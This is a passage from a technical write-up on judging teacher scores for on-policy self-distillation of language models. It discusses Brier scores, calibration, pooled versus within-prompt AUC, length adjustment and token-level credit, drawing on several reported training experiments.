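We can also estimate, more roughly but without assuming constant scores, how the teacher without peers would do on the 109 problems that the failure-only context covers. Its average of 0.2071 includes the 22 problems that the student always solved. If rollouts on those problems had log-probabilities around −0.46, each would add a squared error of about 0.377, and removing them would leave an average of 0.173, which would mean that the failed peer contributed nothing. If their log-probabilities were around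 −0.1, the remaining average would be 0.193, and the failed peer would account for the rest of the difference. Both figures ignore six failed rollouts that have no failed peer, which matter little. Easy problems may well have the higher log-probabilities, so the failed peer could have had some effect on the Brier score.

An average of −0.53 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.59, which looks low for text that the same model wrote. A few unlikely tokens can lower the average a lot. If 90 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and ten have a probability of 0.01, the average probability is 0.89 and the average log-probability is −0.47. The rollouts may also come from a slightly different model. Yu and colleagues describe them as samples from the base model, whereas the instructions in the viviable repository are to prepare them from a training run.

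### Whether the output was near-uniform

The ranking metrics can't show that the teacher's scores were nearly the same, because a teacher that outputs widely spread random numbers also ranks at chance. The Brier score can't show this either. With a success rate of 15%, a constant output of 0.363 has a Brier score of 0.173. A teacher that gives 0.10 to a random half of the rollouts and 0.447 to the rest has the same Brier score on average.

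The gap between the failure-only teacher's AUC and its pairwise accuracy implies that only about 0.5% of success–failure pairs had equal scores. The teacher's output was therefore not constant, but its scores could still have differed only in the third decimal place.

However, the sigmoid makes a narrow range of outputs likely for every teacher in the comparison. It shrinks differences to at most a quarter of their size, so two rollouts whose average log-probabilities differ by 0.1 end up no more than 0.025 apart. Yu and colleagues may well be correct that the failure-only teacher's predictions barely varied, but the same is probably true of the teacher without peers, which also ranks at chance and has a clearly higher Brier score. If both teachers have near-uniform output, that can't explain the difference between their Brier scores.

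### Exponentiating the score

The exponential function more naturally turns an average log-probability into a number between 0 and 1. It gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so −0.1, −0.5 and −1.0 become 0.905, 0.607 and 0.368. These numbers can exceed 0.5, but they still aren't probabilities of success.

The choice of function alone can reverse the Brier column. The imaginary teacher with a constant score of −0.53 now predicts 0.589 for every rollout. Its Brier score is 0.320 in the failure-only context, the worst of the seven, and 0.218 in the second-success context, which ties for the best. The teacher is the same, but its prediction has moved from below 0.5 to above it, so each success now adds less to the Brier score than each failure.

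Exponentiation can work well when most answers are correct. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested it on a two-billion-parameter model that answered questions mostly from a given passage. About 81% of the answers were correct, and the score had an AUC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134, against 0.16 for a constant at the base rate. With the sigmoid, the correct answers alone would have added at least 0.20 to the Brier score, so it would have been worse than the constant's even with a perfect ranking.

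That result depended on averaging over only the answer's tokens. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the entire output, including a longer explanation and some formatting, the AUC fell to 0.64. A teacher that averages over a whole rollout has the same problem, because most of the tokens may have little to do with whether the program passes its tests.

On hard tasks, token probabilities can be far too optimistic. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) used the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities as a model's confidence in its code. GPT-3.5's skill score was −0.09 on short Python functions, 72% of which passed their tests, and −3.39 on repairs of single-line bugs, only 19% of which passed. The sigmoid errs in the other direction, since it favours teachers on hard problems and penalises them on easy ones.

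### Calibration on held-out rollouts

A developer can avoid choosing a function in advance by fitting one to rollouts with known outcomes. Logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, uses

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs)}}$$

and estimates $a$ and $b$ from the data. The conversion that Yu and colleagues use is the special case $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. A free $a$ lifts the limit of 0.5, and a free $b$ lets small differences in log-probability matter as much as the outcomes justify.

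Spiess and colleagues applied logistic calibration to their confidence scores, fitting on four-fifths of the data and predicting the remaining fifth in turn. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it changed which model had the more informative scores:

| Model | Raw Brier score | Raw skill score | Calibrated Brier score | Calibrated skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
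| Codex | 0.34 | −0.38 | 0.22 | +0.14 |

GPT-3.5 looked better before calibration, but its average token probability gave no usable information about whether the code worked. Codex's average token probability was somewhat informative, although its scale was misleading. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few problems, but Codex also had the higher calibrated skill score on the larger set of Python functions, at 0.12 against 0.00.

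Calibrating uninformative scores makes them nearly uniform. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, call this "bucket collapse". They used the lowest token probability in each line of code to predict whether the line would be left unchanged by a minimal repair. For Qwen2.5-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the AUC was 0.54 and the raw skill score was −1.40. After logistic calibration the skill score was 0.00, because the fitted curve gave nearly every line the average rate. The calibration error dropped from 0.58 to 0.01, so judged by that number alone, the calibrated scores would look excellent.

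The failure-only teacher would probably collapse in the same way. Its Brier score should then fall to about 0.128, or possibly lower if its scores also reflect how hard each problem is.

Even if all seven teachers were calibrated, their Brier scores wouldn't be comparable, because an uninformative teacher would keep the lowest score just by having the harder problems. With a success rate of 54%, the teacher that sees two successes and one failure would need a correlation of about 0.70 between its scores and the outcomes to get below 0.128.

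Isotonic calibration is more flexible. It fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. Where outcomes contradict that order, it merges neighbouring scores and gives them all their average success rate. If four rollouts, from lowest to highest score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their Brier score is 0.125, half that of a constant 0.5, but four random scores could easily produce this pattern. Spiess and colleagues preferred logistic calibration because more flexible methods are more likely to overfit a few hundred examples.

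Even the logistic curve sometimes needed more than 64 examples to beat the base rate in their tests, and it kept improving into the hundreds. The LiveCodeBench test has up to 1,048 rollouts, but they have to be split by problem, and there are only 131 problems. Each context also needs its own curve. When Spiess and colleagues applied a curve fitted to single-line completion to whole functions, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

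### The unpublished numbers

Yu and colleagues don't report the success rate of the scored rollouts under each context or the spread of the scores. Both should be easy to recover, because the scripts in the viviable repository save the teacher's scores to a file before calculating any metric.

A success rate near 15% in the failure-only context would confirm that the choice of problems accounts for much of the teacher's low Brier score. The standard deviation of the sigmoid outputs would directly test the claim that they are nearly uniform. Whatever the success rate, a value of 0.01 would support the claim and a value of 0.10 would contradict it. The standard deviation is best calculated both within and across problems, because a teacher's scores may vary only with problem difficulty.

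Measuring the effect of the failed peer also requires the Brier score of the teacher without peers on exactly the rollouts that the failure-only teacher scored. A score of about 0.17 would mean that showing the teacher a failed rollout did not change its Brier score.

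## AUC as a check before training: results on competition mathematics

Scoring a few thousand existing rollouts takes much less compute than training a student, so developers would benefit if they could tell from a teacher's AUC whether the teacher was worth using. Nguyen and colleagues report both AUC and training results for only one setting, and both were poor. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems, scores from the model gpt-oss-20b had an AUC of 0.505. Students trained with these scores reached 24.2% to 33.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for a student trained on outcomes alone.

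### How the mathematics score works

For each rollout, a separate language model, gpt-5.6-luna, read the problem, the reference solution, the verifier's result and the whole attempt, then wrote a helpful text, $C^+$, and a plausible but wrong counterpart, $C^-$. A frozen copy of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model, assigned probabilities to the rollout's tokens with each text in its prompt, and the score came from these probabilities.

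Let $s$ be the problem and the rollout so far, and $v$ a possible next token. A one-sided score is the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. A two-sided score compares the probabilities $q$ that the teacher assigns under the two texts:

$$d(s,v) = \log\frac{q(v \mid s, C^+)}{q(v \mid s, C^-)}.$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.60 with the helpful text, 0.30 with the wrong text and 0.75 under the student. Its one-sided score is −0.22 and its two-sided score is +0.69, so the token looks bad by the first score and good by the second.

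The main AIME score is two-sided. At each position, Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the average score of the possible next tokens, weighted by the student's probabilities. This centres the score, so it reflects only a preference between tokens. They then applied $0.5\tanh(x/0.5)$, which barely changes small values but keeps every score between −0.5 and 0.5. Finally, they averaged the results over the rollout.

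The AUC of 0.505 comes from 4,258 rollouts, of which 2,678 were correct. Its 95% interval, from 0.483 to 0.524, is narrow enough to rule out a useful overall ranking. Marking errors are unlikely to explain the low AUC, because Nguyen and colleagues had already rechecked the answers for mathematical equivalence. That recheck changed between 8.3% and 14.8% of the labels in their score tests.

The feedback model was much better at judging the rollouts directly. In a small pilot with the same inputs, it picked the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 valid comparisons. The inputs therefore contained useful information that the token scores did not reflect, though the pilot used a different and probably stronger model.

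### The five training runs

The outcome-only student received a positive signal for rollouts that did better than the others on the same problem and a negative signal for those that did worse. The other five recipes kept this signal and added some version of the token score. Three added it directly, and two also included a term based on the student's divergence from a reference model.

| Recipe | Accuracy after update 1 | Accuracy after update 49 |
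|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 27.5% | 64.2% |
| Added score, weighted by uncertainty | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| Added score, with extra clipping | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| Added score, with both changes | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| Full divergence term | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Partial divergence term | 23.3% | 25.0% |

The outcome-only student improved by 37 points, while the others barely changed. This is a surprisingly large effect for a score with a chance-level AUC. In the three direct recipes, the token score couldn't reverse the sign of the outcome signal, and random noise of that size would probably slow learning rather than stop it.

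Nguyen and colleagues don't identify a single cause. In a related run, between 57% and 71% of the token score's absolute weight fell on the tenth of tokens where the student was least certain. The direct recipes also made the student's choices more random, but the two divergence recipes gained almost nothing either, even though they didn't have this effect.

Solution length may have affected the results. The outcome-only student ran out of space in 23.3% of its final attempts, compared with at most 4.2% for the others. It may have learned to write longer solutions, while token scores may have discouraged this in the other students, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

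Each recipe had only one training run, so the confidence intervals account for the choice of problems but not for variation between runs. That variation alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 30 to 40 points. The AUC came from rollouts logged during the first 44 updates, so it was not a prediction made before training.

### What pooled, length-adjusted and within-prompt AUC remove

Nguyen and colleagues calculated three versions of AUC for several ways of writing the feedback:

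| Feedback | Pooled | Length-adjusted | Within-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the added-score recipes | 0.505 | 0.474 | 0.499 |
| Written about the rollout being scored | 0.588 | 0.551 | 0.609 |
| Written about another rollout, values masked | 0.512 | 0.485 | 0.516 |
| Written about another rollout, correct and incorrect facts | 0.416 | 0.446 | 0.587 |
| Two identical texts | 0.503 | 0.662 | 0.502 |

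Pooled AUC compares every correct rollout with every incorrect one, and most of these pairs involve two different problems. If 100 problems have the same number of rollouts each, at most 1% of the pairs can come from the same problem. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), an average of 99.05% of pairs came from different problems. For one measure of a model's certainty, the AUC was 0.583 within problems and 0.801 between them. The pooled AUC was 0.799, which almost completely hid the weaker within-problem result.

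Within-prompt AUC removes the effect of everything that is the same for all rollouts of a problem, including its difficulty and topic. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that a score based only on the question must have a within-prompt AUC of exactly 0.5, because all its comparisons are ties. Within-prompt AUC can't be calculated with only one rollout per problem.

Pooled and within-prompt values can also be similar. *Pinocchio* (2026) tested a model that estimates whether an answer is correct, using 397 questions with both correct and incorrect responses. The model's AUC was 0.742 pooled and 0.726 within questions. Randomly shuffling the correct and incorrect labels within each question always lowered the pooled AUC, which confirms that the estimates contained information about individual responses.

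Even a within-prompt comparison can reflect superficial differences between answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a model's internal activations to predict which of two answers to a question would be correct. The predictor chose correctly in 76% of the 185 pairs where the wrong answer stated its conclusion before the correct one did, but in only 52% of the other 52 pairs. Much of its accuracy may have come from detecting when an answer was about to finish.

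Length adjustment removes one such difference. It fits a straight line that predicts the score from the rollout's length, then ranks rollouts by how far they lie above or below the line. In this example, the line falls by 0.10 for every thousand tokens:

| Outcome | Tokens | Score | Predicted from length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,000 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Failure | 2,000 | −0.17 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
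| Success | 3,000 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| Failure | 4,000 | −0.39 | −0.40 | +0.01 |

The raw scores rank the success above the failure in three of the four success–failure pairs, for an AUC of 0.75. After the adjustment, both failures rank above both successes and the AUC is 0, so the scorer did well only because it gave short rollouts higher scores.

After adjustment for length, the AIME score's AUC was 0.474 (interval 0.452 to 0.494), so the score slightly favoured incorrect rollouts. Whether to adjust for length depends on how the score will be used. If failed rollouts tend to be long because the student repeats itself without making progress, length is useful for choosing between finished answers. However, training on a score that tracks length may make the student briefer without improving its reasoning. The adjustment also removes some information about difficulty, since harder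 problems often have longer rollouts, but the result is still a pooled AUC, not a within-prompt one.

In the test with identical texts, the true two-sided score is zero for every token, so the rollouts' scores differ only by tiny numerical errors. The length-adjusted AUC is still 0.662, with an interval from 0.293 to 0.710. A developer should therefore check the spread of the scores before adjusting them for length.

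### A reversal between pooled and within-prompt AUC

Feedback containing correct and incorrect facts from another rollout gave a pooled AUC of 0.416 and a within-prompt AUC of 0.587. The intervals run from 0.347 to 0.484 and from 0.525 to 0.646, so one lies entirely below chance and the other entirely above it. Such a reversal is possible when harder problems have higher scores:

| Problem | Scores of successes | Scores of failures | AUC |
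|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 8 | 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
| Pooled | 2, 3, 4, 8 | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 0.44 |

All six pairs within a problem are in the right order. Of the ten pairs that mix the problems, nine compare a success on the easy problem with a failure on the hard one, and the failure scores higher in all nine. The tenth is in the right order, so the pooled AUC is 7/16, or 0.44.

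Nguyen and colleagues' result similarly suggests that problems with more failures tended to receive higher scores. Unfinished rollouts don't explain this, because the pooled AUC was also 0.416 among rollouts that finished and gave an answer in the required format.

This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups changes or disappears when the groups are combined. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an example in which a location's east–west position has an AUC of 0.73 for predicting where points are dense on a map, but only 0.47 and 0.50 within the map's two halves. Pooling rollouts from agents of different ability can create a similar problem.

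Within-prompt AUC is the more relevant measure for training that compares rollouts of the same problem. Someone who saw only the pooled AUC of 0.416 might reverse the scores, which would lower the within-prompt AUC from 0.587 to 0.413. Ideally the within-prompt scores would also be adjusted for length, since rollouts of the same problem can differ greatly in length.

The highest within-prompt value in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, 0.609, is harder to interpret. It comes from feedback on the rollout being scored, written by a model that already knew whether that rollout had succeeded. Such feedback may identify a real mistake, but it may also make the rollout's wording more likely simply by describing it. In an extreme case, feedback that repeats whatever the student did would give every rollout the maximum score.

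### Negative scores for correct rollouts

A separate AIME experiment used the one-sided score. Over 18 logged updates, the average token score was −0.0334 in correct rollouts and −0.0502 in incorrect ones. Both averages were negative at every update, but the average for correct rollouts was always higher. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 22.5% over the same period.

AUC therefore depends on how the scores rank the rollouts, not on whether the scores are positive or negative. Adding 0.04 to every token's score would make the average positive for correct rollouts and negative for incorrect ones, but would leave the AUC of the rollout averages unchanged. In one set of stored rollouts from a later run, the total one-sided score was negative for 99.28% of the correct rollouts and 99.51% of the incorrect ones, so treating a negative total as a sign of failure would reject nearly every rollout.

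A negative average across all rollouts is expected. The student chose tokens that were likely under its own probabilities, so a teacher with different probabilities and a fixed prompt must give those rollouts a lower log-probability on average than the student does. This doesn't determine the sign for the correct rollouts alone.

A negative average doesn't necessarily harm training either. Subtracting the same amount from the score of every possible next token does not change a standard policy-gradient update on average. The sign does matter if the training method discards tokens with negative scores or uses the sign to label each token as good or bad.

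Summing the token scores penalises long rollouts, as it does with plain log-probabilities, because the scores of correct and incorrect rollouts are both shifted downwards. At the average values above, a correct rollout of 3,000 tokens would total about −100, and an incorrect one of 1,000 tokens about −50. Averaging avoids this, but it dilutes rare, important steps. One token with a score of 0.5 adds only 0.0005 to the average of a 1,000-token rollout.

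### Whether good token credit requires a high AUC

Nguyen and colleagues call a link between scores and the correctness of whole rollouts a useful first screen, though weaker evidence than a test of individual tokens. Some kinds of token score must pass this screen with an AUC above chance to be good, but not all.

*Localizing Credit at the Divergence* defines ideal credit as favouring a token exactly when it raises the student's chance of eventual success. *TPPO* (2026) calls the change in that chance the token's true advantage. Let $V_0$ be the chance of success before the student writes anything, $V_t$ the chance after $t$ tokens, and $R$ the final outcome, 0 or 1. In the setting that *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes, each token is simply added to the text and the only reward comes at the end. The advantage of token $t$ is then $A_t = V_t -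 V_{t-1}$, and the intermediate values cancel when we add up the whole rollout:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = (V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (R - V_{T-1}) = R - V_0.$$

*OPPO* (2026) derives the same identity for its own token scores. If a problem has a 30% chance of success, every successful rollout totals 0.7 and every failed one totals −0.3, regardless of the intermediate steps. A score equal to the advantage times a fixed positive constant must therefore have a within-prompt AUC of 1. An AUC near 0.5 for such a score would be clear evidence of a fault.

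Dividing each total by the rollout's length keeps successes positive and failures negative, so the ranking is still perfect. But the differences become very small. For a 5,000-token success, 0.7 becomes 0.00014, which a slight error in the token scores could easily outweigh.

The argument fails when the scale varies. Nguyen and colleagues' condition for exact local credit allows the scale to be a different positive constant after each piece of text, because the condition concerns only the choice of the next token. For example, a problem might have a 50% chance of success and rollouts of three tokens. The first token moves the chance to 10% or 90%. The second usually moves it slightly back towards 50%, but occasionally settles the outcome. The third settles the outcome if it is still open. The scores equal the advantages at the first and third tokens, but are 100 times the advantages at the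 second.

| Rollouts | Chance of success at each stage | Outcome | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 9/10, 1 | Success | +10.4 |
| 1 | 1/2, 1/10, 1/9, 1 | Success | +1.6 |
| 8 | 1/2, 1/10, 1/9, 0 | Failure | +0.6 |
| 8 | 1/2, 9/10, 8/9, 1 | Success | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1/2, 9/10, 8/9, 0 | Failure | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1/2, 1/10, 0 | Failure | −10.4 |

At every step, the scores rank the possible next tokens correctly and in exactly the right proportions. Yet only 36 of the 100 success–failure pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.36. The large scale makes small changes at the second step outweigh the first step, which is much more important.

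The mean score is still higher for successes (+0.72) than for failures (−0.72). For summed scores of this kind, it is never lower for successes. If $\beta_t$ is the positive scale at token $t$ and $A_t$ is the advantage, the covariance between the total score and the outcome within a problem is the expected value of $\sum_t \beta_t A_t^2$, which can't be negative. The products of advantages from different steps average to zero because each advantage averages zero given the text before it. A difference in mean totals is therefore a better necessary condition than AUC when scales vary, although a few extreme rollouts can make it hard to estimate.

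The scale of likelihood scores naturally varies with the chance of success, $V$. *OPPO* shows that, for small changes, a token's advantage is approximately $V(1-V)$ times the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The log-ratio is about 4 times the advantage when the chance of success is 50%, and about 101 times when it is 1%. This variation doesn't always spoil the ranking. Uncentred log-ratios based on the true success and failure probabilities add up to a change in log-odds and still rank rollouts perfectly.

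Limiting each token's score can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a successful rollout's chance of success drifts from 50% down to 10% in steps of five percentage points, jumps to 90%, drifts down to 10% again and then jumps to 100%. Its advantages total +0.5. Applying $0.5\tanh(x/0.5)$ to each advantage barely changes the small losses but roughly halves the two large gains, so the total becomes −0.26. A failed rollout with the opposite pattern gets +0.26 and ranks above the successful one.

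The main AIME score was centred but also limited in this way, so its near-chance AUC doesn't prove that the underlying token preferences were useless. Nguyen and colleagues caution that not every improvement requires exact local credit, and some students improve under teachers that rank rollouts near chance. A low AUC is a good reason to try a short training run first, but not enough reason to reject a teacher.

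### How to test whether the ranking matters

In the AIME experiment, the score had a chance-level AUC and training went poorly. But the experiment covers only one model and one benchmark, and it has no high-AUC score for comparison, so it can't show whether a better ranking would have produced a better student.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee useful token credit either. A teacher that has seen the correct answer may recognise a matching final answer without judging the reasoning before it. That can be enough to rank short answers well, but it is little help in deciding which steps in a long mathematical solution deserve credit.

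A more direct test would take a teacher with a high within-prompt AUC and reverse the sign of its token scores on a random share of the problems, keeping the model, problems and feedback fixed. If the average within-prompt AUC were 0.90, reversing the scores on a quarter of the problems would lower it to 0.70, and reversing them on half would lower it to 0.50, without changing the size of any score. Training several students at each AUC level would show how much any gain in accuracy depends on the ranking.

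## Teachers that rank rollouts near chance while students improve

In the AIME experiment, a teacher with a chance-level AUC came with poor training results. But Qiu and Agarwal found that students improved a great deal under teachers whose signal separated correct from incorrect rollouts no more reliably than that teacher's. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters by self-distillation on mathematics. Qwen3 has an optional thinking mode, in which it writes a long block of reasoning before its answer, and the teacher and student can use different modes. The largest gains came when the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off, and most of those gains didn't depend on showing the teacher a solution.

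### Using a solution and recognising an error

The teachers can make good use of a worked solution. With one, the 4B model rose from 1.14% to 64.20% on hard problems, the 1.7B model from 2.93% to 40.54%, and the 8B model from 0% to 58.57%. A solution to a different problem made almost no difference. The teachers could also recover from an error in a rollout. When the 4B teacher continued from a point just after an error, it reached a valid solution 88.5% of the time with the worked solution and 66.0% without it.

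The teachers detected few of the errors, and seeing the solution made little difference. They detected 13.0% to 25.5% with the solution and 14.5% to 23.0% without it, and the 4B and 8B teachers did slightly better without it. With the solution, the teachers judged 45% to 53% of the unfinished rollouts correctly. A teacher that approved every rollout would have scored 50%, because half contained no error. Formatting explains some of the low accuracy, because Qiu and Agarwal counted unreadable verdicts as wrong, and 3% to 21% of verdicts were unreadable.

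### The AUC of the teacher's disagreement

A verdict in words isn't what trains the student, so Qiu and Agarwal also tested the token probabilities. They took one correct and one incorrect rollout of similar length for each question, and two stronger models checked the labels. That left 130 to 174 pairs for each model and thinking mode. The score was the average forward KL divergence between teacher and student,

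$$\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)},$$

where $q$ and $\pi$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for each possible next token $v$. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart.

This test treats incorrect rollouts as the positive class, so an AUC above 0.5 means that the teacher's divergence tends to be higher on incorrect rollouts, as a useful measure of disagreement should be. If we used the same divergence as a score for success, an AUC of 0.57 would become 0.43.

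The table shows these AUCs after 100 training updates, for rollouts generated with thinking off. The accuracies are averages over five sets of competition problems, also with thinking off.

| Model | AUC, teacher with solution | AUC, teacher with problem only | Untrained student | Trained by teacher with solution | Trained by teacher with problem only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.571 | 0.561 | 8.67% | 8.51% | 9.87% |
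| 4B | 0.569 | 0.547 | 16.08% | 28.66% | 43.87% |
| 8B | 0.484 | 0.499 | 18.35% | 36.07% | 44.67% |

All six AUC intervals include 0.5. With the solution, the 8B teacher had the lowest AUC but its student gained the most, while the 1.7B teacher had the highest AUC and its student didn't improve. When the students were tested with thinking on, the 1.7B student gained the most, at 5.3 points, while the 8B student gained 2.1 and the 4B student lost 0.2. Three models with overlapping intervals can't establish a relationship between AUC and student improvement in either direction, but they show that a student can double its accuracy under a teacher with an AUC of about 0.5.

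There is only weak evidence that the solution helped the ranking, even for a while. For the 4B model with thinking off, the AUC was about 0.08 higher with the solution at updates 20, 40 and 60. But Qiu and Agarwal made 60 such comparisons during training, across models, modes, checkpoints and two versions of the divergence. Five had intervals that excluded zero, and about three would be expected to by chance.

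The students trained on the second version of the divergence, which caps each possible token's contribution at 0.05. With the solution, its final AUCs ranged from 0.417 to 0.508. The lowest, for the 1.7B model with thinking on, had an interval of 0.342 to 0.494, which is entirely below 0.5, so that model's training loss tended to be larger on correct rollouts.

Qiu and Agarwal call ranking whole rollouts "a coarse diagnostic rather than a necessary condition" for learning from individual tokens. That seems right for this score. The divergence has no sign, so it measures how much the teacher would change a passage but not whether the change would help. It also covers only tokens 513 to 1,024, so it may miss the decisive mistake. Even though the AUC here is near chance, the teacher's log-probabilities, which do have a direction, could still rank the same rollouts better.

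In a more local test, the student wrote four possible continuations of 128 tokens each, starting just before a known error. One selector chose the continuation to which the student assigned the highest probability, and the other chose the one whose likelihood the teacher's solution raised most. For the 1.7B model, the second selector's choices led to a correct answer 63.09% of the time, compared with 57.38% for the first. For the larger models the differences were +0.67 and −1.17 points, both within the margin of error. Yet with thinking off, the larger models were the ones whose students improved.

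### Why a teacher without the solution can help

If the teacher can't tell good rollouts from bad ones, the student must be learning something else from it, likely the effects of thinking mode. The untrained 4B model solves 60.42% of the competition problems with thinking on and 16.08% with it off. The teacher's probabilities come from the model with thinking on and the student's from the model with it off, so copying the teacher can make the student behave more like the thinking model. Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage", though they say the mechanism is unresolved.

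A teacher that ranks rollouts near chance can still improve a student if it favours a better way of working on correct and incorrect rollouts alike. For example, if a student skips a useful check in every rollout, a teacher that favours checking can help even if its disagreement with the student is equally large on successes and failures.

Showing the teacher the solution still helped in some cases. With thinking off, students whose teachers saw the solution were ahead by 1.0 to 1.9 points after 20 updates. By update 100, students whose teachers saw only the problem led by 15.2 points for the 4B model and 8.6 for the 8B model, and their smaller lead for the 1.7B model was within the margin of error. With thinking on, the 1.7B student still scored 2.6 points higher when its teacher saw the solution.

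When teacher and student both have thinking on, the only difference is that the teacher sees the solution. A teacher given only the problem therefore starts out identical to the student and produces no update. In this setting, standard self-distillation with the solution left the three students 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting accuracy. Its final AUCs were 0.517, 0.448 and 0.549, again close to chance. So an AUC near 0.5 came with large gains in one setting and losses in another.

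A method called Purified OPSD turned those losses into gains of 0.7 to 1.9 points. It also scores the rollout with the solution but without the question, and removes the preferences that the solution produces by itself. The remaining preferences better reflect how the solution bears on the problem. The solution evidently contained useful information, but the standard training target mixed it with a preference for the solution's own text.

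### Rankings within a problem

Maniparambil and colleagues compared rollouts of the same problem. They used every problem that had both correct and incorrect rollouts: 34 logic puzzles, 28 mathematics problems at one difficulty level and 49 at another. Each problem had exactly two correct rollouts. Two teachers, each with the reference solution in its prompt, scored rollouts by Qwen3-1.7B, and success was the positive class.

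Maniparambil and colleagues tested both the average KL divergence and the average change in log-probability that the solution caused. The brackets contain 95% intervals:

| Problems | Teacher | AUC of divergence | AUC of log-probability change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (34) | 1.7B | 0.598 (0.451 to 0.740) | 0.396 (0.260 to 0.536) |
| Logic (34) | 8B | 0.435 (0.295 to 0.582) | 0.630 (0.490 to 0.759) |
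| Easier maths (28) | 1.7B | 0.609 (0.448 to 0.780) | 0.487 (0.329 to 0.634) |
| Easier maths (28) | 8B | 0.495 (0.341 to 0.668) | 0.529 (0.364 to 0.686) |
| Harder maths (49) | 1.7B | 0.602 (0.490 to 0.709) | 0.425 (0.317 to 0.527) |
| Harder maths (49) | 8B | 0.566 (0.456 to 0.679) | 0.481 (0.368 to 0.596) |

The intervals come from a bootstrap clustered by problem. Each of the 2,000 resamples contains as many problems as the original sample, drawn at random with replacement, and includes all the rollouts of each drawn problem. The middle 95% of the AUCs calculated from these resamples form the interval. Drawing individual rollouts instead would treat several attempts at one problem as if they were attempts at different problems, which would usually make the interval too narrow.

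All twelve intervals include 0.5, but they are so wide that this is only weak evidence that the teachers can't rank rollouts. The standard error on the logic puzzles is about 0.07, so if the true AUC were 0.65, an experiment of this size would distinguish it from 0.5 only about half the time.

The 1.7B teacher's divergence also has an AUC of about 0.60 in all three sets. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise estimates, gives an AUC of 0.60 with an interval of about 0.53 to 0.68, which excludes the chance level of 0.5. This is the most striking of four combinations, and the 8B teacher doesn't show the same pattern, so it may be a coincidence. If the pattern is real, it doesn't favor the method, because the solution changes the teacher's probabilities more on correct rollouts than on incorrect ones.

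Pooling the problems would have given more decisive but misleading results. On the logic puzzles, a rollout's length alone had a pooled AUC of 0.71. Some of the teachers' pooled AUCs also differed from 0.5, but so did those of teachers shown a solution to a different problem.

A reference-conditioned teacher still helped in training. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles with four to eight characters, then tested it on puzzles with nine to eleven. GRPO alone reached 50.9%, and adding a teacher that saw the correct derivation raised this to 56.7%. Adding another term, from a teacher that saw a critique of the rollout, raised it to 60.6%, or 59.3% when the student wrote the critiques.

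In this kind of training, the verifier determines whether the tokens of a rollout should become more or less likely, and the reference-conditioned teacher only adjusts how much each token changes. The teacher's scores therefore don't need to separate successful rollouts from failed ones. The comparison is inexact because the AUCs come from Qwen3 models and the training results from an Olmo model. The training results also include only one accuracy figure per method, with no range across repeated runs.

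A smaller experiment used four puzzles with 16 characters, each of which Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed in all 64 attempts. AUC is undefined on such puzzles because there are no successes to compare with the failures. With GRPO, the student eventually solved only one of the four. With the critique-based signal, which still works when every rollout in a group fails, it solved two of the other three. This was a single run of 30 steps, so it shows only that such a signal can help where there are no successes to rank.

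### Teachers that see an incorrect solution

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, asked whether the teacher's solution has to be correct. They collected solutions from a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and kept only the problems for which it produced both a correct and an incorrect solution. They then trained two 4-billion-parameter students by self-distillation, one on text problems and the other on problems with images.

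On text problems, the student's accuracy rose by 1.95 points whether the teacher saw correct or incorrect solutions. On image problems, it rose by 3.69 points with correct solutions and 2.98 with incorrect ones. Most of the image gain came from 3,044 test problems that the larger model had solved and the untrained student had not. On those problems, the gains were 11.8 and 11.1 points, a difference within the noise. Correctness mattered more when the image student imitated the solutions directly through supervised training, which raised its overall accuracy by 2.06 points with correct solutions and 0.93 with incorrect ones.

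To find out why, Radevski and colleagues compared the updates that different solutions would cause. At each token, the update points from the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. They measured each update's cosine similarity with the update from a correct solution, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

| What the teacher sees | Image problems | Text problems |
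|---|---|---|
| A second correct solution | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| An incorrect solution | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| The same correct solution with a wrong final answer | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| A correct solution to another problem | 0.34 | 0.63 |

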